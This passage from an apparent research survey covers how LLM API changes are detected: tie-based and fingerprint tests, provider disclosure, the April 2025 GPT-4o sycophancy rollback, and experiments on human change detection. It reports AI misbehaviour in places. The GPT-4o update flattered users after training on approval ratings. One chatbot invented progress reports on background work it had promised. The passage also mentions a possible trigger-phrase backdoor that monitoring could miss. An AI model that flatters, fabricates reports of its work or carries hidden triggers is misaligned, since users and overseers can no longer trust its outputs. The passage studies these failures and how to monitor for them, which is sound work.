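For an exact tie, g is zero and each token comes up half the time. Suppose an update raises g to 0.01. The first token's probability then rises from 50% to 50.2% at a temperature of 1, which is almost undetectable, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. If one token already leads by 1, the same update has no visible effect at the low temperature, because the model picks that token every time both before and after. The proof extends this to any number of tied tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to infinity for tied prompts and to zero for all others.

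Limited numerical precision and hardware noise make exact ties for the most likely next token common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the monitor sends a thousand or more very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, then three times each in every later check. If a tied prompt now gives the same token every time, the tie has probably broken.

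Three matching samples from one prompt would be weak evidence that a tie has broken, because two tokens that are still tied will produce a match a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening by chance on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Model equality testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one usable prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method can fail on endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the monitor never sees the first token. Prompts tied for one model are usually not tied for another, so the monitor may have to search again after each change.

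### Fingerprints and word counts

Leshin, Shah and colleagues avoid that search in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) by using the same prompts for every endpoint. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests, usually within ten minutes, and converts the first token of each reply into a list of numbers. These lists form the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the monitor calculates an energy distance for each prompt, which is twice the average distance between an old and a new reply, minus the average distance between two old replies, minus the average distance between two new ones. It adds up these energy distances and runs a permutation test. When the evidence accumulated from successive fingerprints crosses a threshold, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

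In a controlled trial with hourly fingerprints, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but the trial covered only five kinds of change on a local machine.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare features of whole texts, such as length, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For length, this test finds the word count at which the share of shorter texts differs most between two samples. They generated 22,000 reviews, news stories and tweets with each of five older OpenAI models. To imitate a model that changes while the monitor is collecting data, they mixed texts from an older and a newer model. With samples of 11,000 texts, comparing word counts detected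 a change of three percentage points in the newer model's share of the mix 97% of the time. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point change 84% of the time but never detected a one-point change.

Larger changes can be detected with less text. Dima and colleagues also added a line to the system prompt of a Llama 3 model, telling it to ignore the statement that it was "the brightest and happiest LLM ever" or, in another version, the "darkest and saddest". Individual book reviews from the altered model looked normal, but with 3,000 reviews per version the test easily detected both changes. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line. It also fell with the happy line, to 0.48, which someone reading the prompt would have had no reason to expect.

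### What monitoring of commercial endpoints found

Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each endpoint's responses from one 24-hour period with those from the next, and reported a change only if the distance between the two sets was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This rule should give few false alarms, but it misses many small changes that the method could otherwise detect.

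| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in models whose weights anyone can download. The company hosting such a model can quantize it or change the software around it, so the model may be less stable than users expect from a fixed file. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. So nobody outside these companies can tell how many of the 37 changes were real, or what they were.

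The B3IT study followed 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes this as a silent change with a public announcement. The change was silent in that a program requesting the old name got answers from the new model, and its owner would have known only by reading the changelog. Two more of the eight affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other providers, around the time that Together AI announced it was redirecting that model too.

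In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November, almost every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 at DeepInfra had triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. Alarms at nearly every check probably don't indicate drift in the sense of a lasting change. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests across machines that gave different results.

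Better disclosure by developers would make some of these tests unnecessary. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI developers on what they publish about changes to their models after release. All nine offered dated or numbered versions through their APIs, but only two published a central list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model behind an endpoint was the one evaluated for safety. Six also restricted benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, which may discourage independent testing.

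### Detecting a change and detecting harm

These alarms don't show whether a model has become less useful or less safe, which is what users and regulators want to know. Parasail's new hardware, for example, may have affected neither. One suspected change at Chutes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. A more sensitive test will detect more of these harmless changes.

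Tests become less sensitive when they are adjusted to ignore harmless changes. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, considers a provider that secretly answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers differ from one another because they choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. When the company recalibrated two older tests, including model equality testing, to accept all these legitimate settings, neither could detect the substitution with 200 requests. The company's own method finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that still look too unlikely to have come from the advertised model. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases, with at most 6.9% false alarms on 26 honest endpoints. In one of the other three cases, it never detected the substitute,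 which was an older version of the same model. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, and someone has to list the harmless settings in advance.

Whether a model has become worse may depend on the questions it is asked. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examines switches between commercial models by asking each benchmark question 50 times before and after the switch. In all nine comparisons, performance reliably improved on some questions and reliably declined on others. Even where the average score rose, performance reliably declined on up to 8.3% of the questions. A customer whose work resembles those questions may therefore get worse results despite the higher average.

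Even with access to the weights, harmful fine-tuning can be hard to detect. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports attempts to distinguish it from benign fine-tuning by examining the updated weights. The best method had an AUC of 0.995 when 5% of the training was harmful, but only 0.718 when 1% was. Simpler measures, such as the size of the update, became competitive mainly when the harmful share was much larger. The size of an update does not reliably show whether it is dangerous.

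A test of the bare model can also miss changes in the harness. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's website gave ratings from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. About a week later, it gave ratings of 70 to 75. The average through the API was 24.8 both times, so a monitor testing the API would have had no reason to raise an alarm. On November 7, Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation. One claim is a narrow basis for judging a chatbot, but the ratings show that the website and the API can change separately. Kirgis and colleagues point to a similar gap at OpenAI, whose router sends sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models.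 Researchers cannot run automated tests of this routing at scale.

Chauvin and colleagues accept that their tests do not identify harm, so they propose running them often and investigating more thoroughly after each alarm. This could save a lot of money. DailyBench, an earlier project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. If a proper safety evaluation costs $100, running it daily on one endpoint costs $36,500 a year. Running it only after an alarm, at the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, costs about $86, plus 14 cents for the alarms. Abraham and Bucknall would shift some of this work to providers by requiring them to disclose or re-evaluate when capabilities, behavior or components change.

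The proposal works for changes in the model, but if a change elsewhere in the product doesn't set off the alarm, no investigation starts. To catch such changes in a product like Grok's website, the monitor has to test the website itself or run the expensive evaluation on a schedule.

An attacker might fine-tune a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for such isolated changes, since ordinary prompts would not reveal them. But the fine-tuning would also alter the model's weights, and log probability tracking might be sensitive enough to detect that even if every visible answer looked normal.

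The other reply is to build a tolerance into the test, as Richter and colleagues do. Their tolerance limits the size of a change, whether it is an improvement or a decline. In one experiment, they measured how much adding worked examples to the prompt changed Llama 3's translations and used that as the tolerance. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya, a much better translator. The test reported a change in nearly every run after 100 samples, but a regulator using it would still have to find out whether the change was an improvement.

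A limit on the size of a change can still rule out widespread harm. If two versions give different results on only 1% of requests, the share of good results cannot have fallen by more than one percentage point. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes DISCERN, a method that uses this fact to approve some updates without anyone grading the answers, and otherwise grades only the requests on which the versions' results differ. Abbas and colleagues recommend a similar statistic, the share of requests for which an update changes the type of outcome, such as answering or declining. They use it to find requests to inspect, since a change may be for the better. Randomness limits both methods. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT versions in which repeated runs of the same version gave different results 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, so a 1% limit would be impossible to meet there.

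A test for harm should also require evidence that an update is safe, rather than approve it because no harm was found. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulates an update that improves 31 of 32 groups of requests but makes the other slightly worse than the tolerance allows. With 512 observations per group, a rule that blocked the update only if it found significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence that every group was within the tolerance released it in 2.6%. The stricter rule also blocks more safe updates, because each additional group is another chance to fail.

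*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) also warns that small losses can add up over repeated approvals. With a tolerance of two percentage points, five updates that each lose 1.9 points could all pass and leave the model 9.5 points worse. Comparing every update with the original baseline, as well as with the previous version, would expose the decline. Both comparisons need a score for the behavior in question, and Richter and colleagues note that nobody has yet settled how to construct one for complex behaviors such as deception.

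## The case for human judgment: the GPT-4o sycophancy update

The tests described so far either measure something that a person chose in advance or detect that outputs have changed without showing what the change means. Advocates of human monitors argue that someone who talks to a model for hours can notice that it has become strange without having decided beforehand what to look for.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that researchers and engineers neglect this ability because they instinctively trust a measurement over a gut feeling. When they have hundreds of measurements of a model, they can easily believe that nothing important is missing. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos explains that in these cases the company has usually collected its data correctly but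 measured the wrong thing.

Lambert's example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update before the launch, even though its metrics looked good.

### How OpenAI reviewed the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes four kinds of review, including A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one.

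| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Conversations between the model and experienced model designers | "Felt" slightly off to some testers |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
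| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

The vibe checks were deliberately informal. The testers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, but they also relied on taste. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model tracked sycophancy.

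*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check and found that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users too lavishly.

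OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experts disliked how it felt. The company launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, wrote in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the company's biggest mistake was to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

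### Launch and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly went against the Model Spec.

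By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took two or three days, which is short compared with the detectors in the earlier examples, and was due in large part to people reading the replies.

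They had reacted more slowly to the previous version. The rollback made GG, an update from late March, the default again, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails were also a human signal of a change that nobody was measuring, but GG stayed in use. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mentions any objection from the testers to GG. If the testers compared each update mainly with the one before it, they could have noticed the jump from GG to HH and still missed a slower decline.

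### What the metrics measured

The A/B test apparently measured user approval well enough, and approval went up, so noise does not explain the good results. A quickest detector set to flag a fall in approval would not have raised an alarm.

Suppose users normally give a thumbs-up to 90% of the replies they rate, and the company runs a CUSUM designed to detect a fall to 85%. Each thumbs-up subtracts 0.057 from the sum and each thumbs-down adds 0.405. At the normal rate, the average contribution is about −0.011 per rating. If flattery raises approval to 93%, the average becomes −0.025, so evidence against a decline builds up more than twice as fast. Collecting more ratings would not help. A detector watching for changes in both directions might raise an alarm, but the chart would show an improvement.

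Tests that outsiders run on an endpoint would not have resolved the problem either. At best they would have shown that the model had changed, which OpenAI already knew because it had made the change.

Training had also made approval a less trustworthy measure than usual. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result, so it was partly testing whether the model had learned to earn approval, as the new reward had trained it to do. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Flattery that pleases a user in a single reply may become tiresome or harmful after a week.

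Lambert also raises the possibility that the new model was a better assistant in most conversations and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the average approval rating was accurate but was the wrong measure to use. A tester who happened to ask for personal advice could have found the fault in minutes.

### Unmeasured and unmeasurable changes

Sycophancy can be measured statistically. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had built an evaluation for it in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler blames the failure on OpenAI not having run the right tests.

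OpenAI had such tests within months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In a 2026 passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality. A CUSUM could monitor any of these rates.

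The episode therefore supports the claim that people can notice a change before anyone has thought to measure it. It does not support the broader claim that people perceive things no statistic can capture, because a detector can monitor for the change once people have described it. The narrower claim is still a strong argument for human monitors, since there will always be behaviors that nobody has listed yet.

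A similar but stranger case followed the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Use of such words grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time the counts helped to locate the cause. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", because a reward used to train that personality favored metaphors about such creatures.

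No one would have set up a detector for the word "goblin" in advance. A broad test of word frequencies might have found the increase, but the use of thousands of words shifts with every new model, and someone would still have had to decide that this one deserved attention.

People may not keep this advantage. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges at OpenAI look for conversations where the user's mood gets worse, then work out what the model did wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. The judges found problems without being given a list of faults to look for, including a chatbot that promised to work in the background and then invented reports of its progress. They also rediscovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone. More capable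 judges did better, so the method should improve as models do.

It might still have missed the April update, because the search starts with users who become upset, and the users who tried HH before launch liked it. People who enjoy being flattered may show no drop in mood for the judges to find. Sheahan reports that the judges also caught some problems that users seemed not to notice, but only in conversations where something had already gone wrong.

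### OpenAI's promises and later launches

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics such as A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

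The measurements are the easiest part to verify. Besides the sycophancy tests for GPT-5, OpenAI added evaluations of mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch safety review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) described new alignment evaluations that could block a model even from internal use.

Whether OpenAI has blocked a launch on its testers' impressions is much harder to establish. There seems to be no public report of one, but a company has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release. The launches it did go ahead with suggest that a warning before launch does not settle the matter:

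- GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025 although both of its versions did slightly worse than their predecessors on emotional reliance in offline tests, and the Instant version also did slightly worse on mental health. For mental health, OpenAI had early live measurements that pointed weakly toward an improvement. Both offline scores rose again with OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.2.
- When employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed its fondness for goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.
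- The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol launched despite the conflict between simulated and live results on self-harm described earlier. In the simulations, OpenAI had measured a fall in the share of acceptable replies from the previous model's 0.967 to 0.901.

These decisions differ in some ways from the one in April 2025. A patch was a reasonable response to goblins, which do little harm. The other two warnings were measurements taken on deliberately difficult conversations, and the live data on GPT-5.6 Sol covered undesirable replies, not just whether users were pleased. But the cases show how much room a promise to "block" leaves for judgment when different kinds of evidence conflict.

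### How much a tester's hunch is worth

OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative signals is good only if those signals are usually right, and the sycophancy episode cannot establish that. Accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault before the launch, which would make the case for human judgment considerably stronger. On OpenAI's account, the testers had only a feeling that took on meaning after later events.

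Both accounts come from people who already knew the outcome, so they are open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. "Slightly off" could describe a model that flatters, but it could equally describe one that is curt or merely unfamiliar. If the update had gone well, the same remark would probably have been forgotten. Even Lambert, who sides with the testers, writes that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky and that people can convince themselves a model is good or bad.

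The evidential value of a tester's objection depends on how often testers object to updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioral fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones. If they also object to 40% of the sound ones, the likelihood ratio of an objection is 2, and an update that draws one has an 18% chance of being faulty. If they object to only 5% of the sound ones, the ratio is 16 and the chance is 64%. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often testers miss faulty updates or object to sound ones.

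Even an 18% chance might justify a delay. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and taking a few days to ask the testers what bothered them and then measure it would have done little harm by comparison. But permanently blocking an update on the same evidence would be wrong more than four times out of five.

A useful record of testers' accuracy would contain predictions they wrote before launch. For each update, including those that seem fine, every tester would state which behavior has changed, in which direction, and the probability that it will be a problem. Someone who has not seen the predictions would later measure those behaviors in real conversations, using criteria fixed beforehand. Testers should also occasionally receive the unchanged model under a new name. Their false alarm rate would be the share of these trials in which they report that the model feels different.

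The goblin case comes closer to this standard than the sycophancy case. The researcher named two words before anyone had counted them, and the count then showed that both had become more common. But OpenAI published the story because the suspicion was correct, and it does not say how many other suspected tics the same check ruled out.

Collecting enough cases would take many years. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, if one in ten were faulty, ten years of records would contain only five faulty updates. Scoring each named behavior separately and including candidates that never launch would give many more data points. Including those candidates would also make it possible to check warnings that stopped a launch. The public never uses a blocked version, so the company would have to measure the suspected behavior itself to learn whether the tester was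 right.

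## Experiments on how people judge whether a process has changed

Laboratory experiments can measure how well people judge change, and they don't require years of records. The experimenter builds an artificial process, knows when it changes, and can calculate how confident a perfect reasoner would be, after each observation, that it has changed. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s. Some found that people are too quick to see a change, others found that they are too slow, and more recent work has found a pattern that accounts for both results.

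### Red and blue urns

Much of the recent work builds on three experiments that Massey and Wu ran at the University of Chicago and reported in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). In the first, 40 subjects watched a computer draw balls one at a time from an urn with mostly red balls. Before any draw, the computer could switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. After each draw, subjects stated the probability that the computer had switched. Each subject judged 18 series of ten draws.

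Throughout each series, the screen showed subjects the transition probability and the contents of the urns, so they did not have to work out how the process behaved. The transition probability was the chance of a switch before each draw, and it was 2, 5, 10 or 20%. The contents of the urns determine diagnosticity, which Massey and Wu define as the share of red balls in the red urn divided by their share in the blue urn. With shares of 60% and 40%, the diagnosticity is 1.5 and a single ball is weak evidence. With 75% and 25% it is 3, and with 90% and 10% it is 9.

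Subjects could earn or lose up to 10 cents per answer, under a formula that rewarded them for stating their true beliefs. After each series, they learned whether and when the switch had happened.

The correct answers come from the update behind Shiryaev's rule, in which the new odds are (old odds + q) / (1 − q) × L. L equals the diagnosticity for a blue ball and 1 divided by the diagnosticity for a red ball. Suppose the transition probability q is 2%, the diagnosticity is 1.5 and the first three balls are blue. The odds start at zero, and the first ball raises them to 0.02/0.98 × 1.5, or 0.031. The second ball raises them to (0.031 + 0.02)/0.98 × 1.5, or 0.077, and the third to 0.149, which is a probability of 13%. The table shows the correct answers for the same three balls in the four most extreme of the 12 combinations.

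| Transition probability | Diagnosticity | After one blue ball | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 52% | 71% |
| 2% | 9 | 16% | 65% | 95% |
| 20% | 9 | 69% | 96% | 99.7% |

Three blue balls can therefore mean that a switch is unlikely or almost certain. Someone who looked only at the colors would give the same answer in every row.

### System neglect

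Massey and Wu expected people to tend to make that mistake. Their hypothesis, system neglect, is that people react mainly to the signals they see and too little to the diagnosticity and transition probability of the system that produces them.

They adapted the idea from the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who had studied how people weigh evidence when the process producing it doesn't change. Suppose a coin is biased 70% toward either heads or tails, with equal probability. People find four heads in five flips more convincing than 32 heads in 60, because 80% is a more striking proportion than 53%. But the probability that the coin favors heads depends only on the surplus of heads over tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds by 7/3. Four heads in five flips is a surplus of three, which gives a probability of 93%, while 32 in 60 is a surplus of four, which gives 97%.

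System neglect predicts that people will react to signals in much the same way in every setting. They will therefore react too strongly in a stable and noisy setting, where one signal should hardly move their estimate, and too weakly in an unstable and precise one. The prediction is only relative, so a cautious person might underreact in every setting and still show system neglect, as long as the underreaction is worst where changes are frequent and signals are clear.

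To test this, Massey and Wu compared how far subjects raised their estimates after a blue ball with how far they should have raised them. They calculated the correct rise from each subject's own previous estimate, so that an earlier mistake would not count twice. In the most stable and noisy condition, the median correct revision was 5.6 percentage points and the subjects' was 2.2. In the most unstable and precise condition, the correct revision was 23.1 points and the subjects' was 11.6. Subjects underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the shortfall in points generally grew as the system became less stable and more precise.

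These figures support system neglect less strongly than they seem to. Subjects made 39% of the correct revision in the stable condition and 50% in the unstable one, so they fell proportionally further short in the stable condition. The amount of underreaction also depends on whether responses are summarized by medians or means. Massey and Wu (2003), in *Understanding under- and over-reaction*, used means for the same experiment and found overreaction in six of the 12 conditions. Some subjects probably made very large revisions, which raise a mean much more than a median.

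The better evidence comes from fitting a distorted version of the update to the subjects' answers. This version multiplies the transition probability by one weight and raises the diagnosticity to the power of another, so a weight of 1 means no distortion. The weight for transition probability fell from 1.69 when the true value was 2% to 0.50 when it was 20%, so subjects answered as if these probabilities were 3.4% and 10%. The weight for diagnosticity fell from 1.78 when the true value was 1.5 to 0.78 when it was 9, so they answered as if these values were 2.1 and 5.6. Subjects responded to the differences between systems, but they treated a tenfold difference in transition probability as threefold.

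Because of these mistakes, subjects earned $11.62 on average, while perfect Bayesian updating would have earned them $14.23. Answering 50% every time would have earned $9, so subjects got about half of the $5.23 that perfect updating would have added.

### Ruling out carelessness

Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because a careless answer is almost bound to be too high when the correct answer is close to zero and too low when it is close to 100%. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second experiment with 32 undergraduates, in which the correct answer after the sixth and last ball was always close to 40, 50 or 60%.

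The experimenters paired series that suggested a switch with stable, noisy systems, and series that did not with unstable, precise ones, so that the correct answers were almost the same. Three red balls followed by three blue ones give a 41% probability of a switch when the transition probability is 5% and the diagnosticity is 1.5. The series red, red, blue, red, blue, red gives almost the same probability when the values are 15% and 4. Carelessness should affect both answers equally, but subjects tended to answer too high in the stable, noisy systems and too low in the unstable, precise ones. The difference was in the predicted direction in 23 of 27 comparisons between systems, and in most comparisons for 29 of the 32 subjects.

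Because Massey and Wu chose these series instead of drawing them at random, subjects might have stopped believing the numbers on the screen. Massey and Wu think this unlikely, since subjects would have needed a keen sense of which series each system normally produces. The task was difficult. Subjects earned $7.70 on average, only 50 cents more than they would have earned by always answering 50%, while a Bayesian would have earned $10.16.

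### Predictions instead of probabilities

The third experiment was closer to the decision a monitor has to make. Fifty students predicted the color of the next ball and received 9 cents for each correct prediction. This time they overreacted overall, changing their prediction on 16.1% of draws, compared with 11.3% for a Bayesian. They predicted 64% of the balls correctly, compared with 69% for the Bayesian.

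The correct strategy is to predict blue as soon as the probability of a switch exceeds 50%. In the most stable and noisy system, subjects first predicted blue when that probability was 11% on average. In the most unstable and precise system, they waited until it was 90%.

The 11% figure exaggerates how hasty the subjects were. In that system, it takes at least seven blue balls, even in an unbroken run, before blue becomes the right prediction, so almost any stray guess of blue will come when the probability of a switch is low. The 90% figure is stronger evidence that subjects were slow in the other system. A single blue ball there already raises the probability of a switch to around 70%, so many subjects must have waited for a second one.

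Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities start from their previous answer and adjust it too little, whereas people who choose between two colors can't make small adjustments. If so, the same monitor could seem to react too little when asked for a probability and too much when asked whether to raise an alarm.

### Replications and forecasts

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) repeated the first experiment with 30 people in a brain scanner, using transition probabilities of 1, 5 and 10%. Two more groups of 30 served as controls. One judged which urn the balls came from when no switch was possible, and the other only typed in numbers.

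The main group showed the same pattern as Massey and Wu's subjects. The table gives the values people effectively used in each experiment, inferred from the fitted weights.

| | True value | Massey and Wu: treated as | Wang and colleagues: treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition probability | 1% | – | 3.7% |
| | 2% | 3.4% | – |
| | 5% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| | 10% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| | 20% | 10% | – |
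| Diagnosticity | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| | 3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| | 9 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

Wang and colleagues measured how much their subjects responded to the diagnosticity of the data and to how often the process changed, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the quantity completely) to 1 (responding to it correctly). On average, subjects were closer to 0 for both. How much a person neglected one quantity did not predict how much they neglected the other, so someone who allows properly for noisy data may still misjudge how often things change. The control group that knew no switch could happen also gave too little weight to differences in diagnosticity, so this part of the bias isn't specific to judging change.

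The pattern also appears when people see numbers instead of colored balls. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen had people forecast the next value in a series (*Demand Forecasting Behavior*, 2011). A good forecaster moves the old forecast toward the latest value by a fraction that depends on the system. If the underlying level never changes, every surprise is noise and the right fraction is 0. If the lasting changes are four times as large as the noise, the right fraction is 0.94.

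In the original experiment, the average fractions were 0.39 for the stable series and 0.70 for the unstable one. In *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated both cases with 274 students at two universities. The fractions were 0.37 and 0.79 at the University of Texas at Dallas, and 0.29 and 0.79 at the University of Michigan. All three groups thus reacted too much in the stable series and too little in the unstable one. When the correct fractions are near 0 and 1, forecasters can err mainly in the predicted direction, a problem Massey and Wu's second experiment was designed to avoid. Even so, moving a forecast about a third of the way toward pure noise is a considerable overreaction.

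### Practice and feedback

Massey and Wu's subjects faced new parameters in every series, so they had little chance to get used to any one system. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) instead assigned each of 240 students to one of the 12 systems for 20 series, and told them after each series which urn every ball had come from.

The feedback helped only a little. Students earned $11.05 on average, while a Bayesian would have earned $12.95. Their earnings relative to a Bayesian's improved significantly only in some of the systems with a diagnosticity of 9. In the last four series, 40 of 48 comparisons between systems still fit the pattern of system neglect. Li, Massey and Wu's 2013 draft, *Learning to Detect Change*, reported that average performance improved with experience, from 84% to 87% of a Bayesian's earnings. The published version uses a stricter statistical test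 and finds no reliable improvement overall.

Li and colleagues explain the poor learning by how well the lesson of one series applies to the next. They describe people as raising their estimate by a fixed amount after a blue ball and changing it by another fixed amount after a red one. With well-chosen amounts, this rule comes close to the correct answers in every system.

In one series with a diagnosticity of 9 and a transition probability of 2%, the most profitable rule was to go up 50 points after blue and down 27 after red. The same rule earned an average of 76 cents out of a possible 80 on the other series from that system, so a student who learned from the first series would have done well afterward.

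The result was very different for a series with a diagnosticity of 3 and a transition probability of 10%. The switch had happened before the second ball, so the most profitable rule was to raise the estimate by 38 points after blue and by 20 even after red. On other series, this rule's earnings ranged from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents and averaged 22 cents. Students improved more in systems where the best rule for one series also worked for others. A monitor who changes habits after one memorable incident has the same problem, since the reaction that would have been best in that incident may be wrong for the next one.

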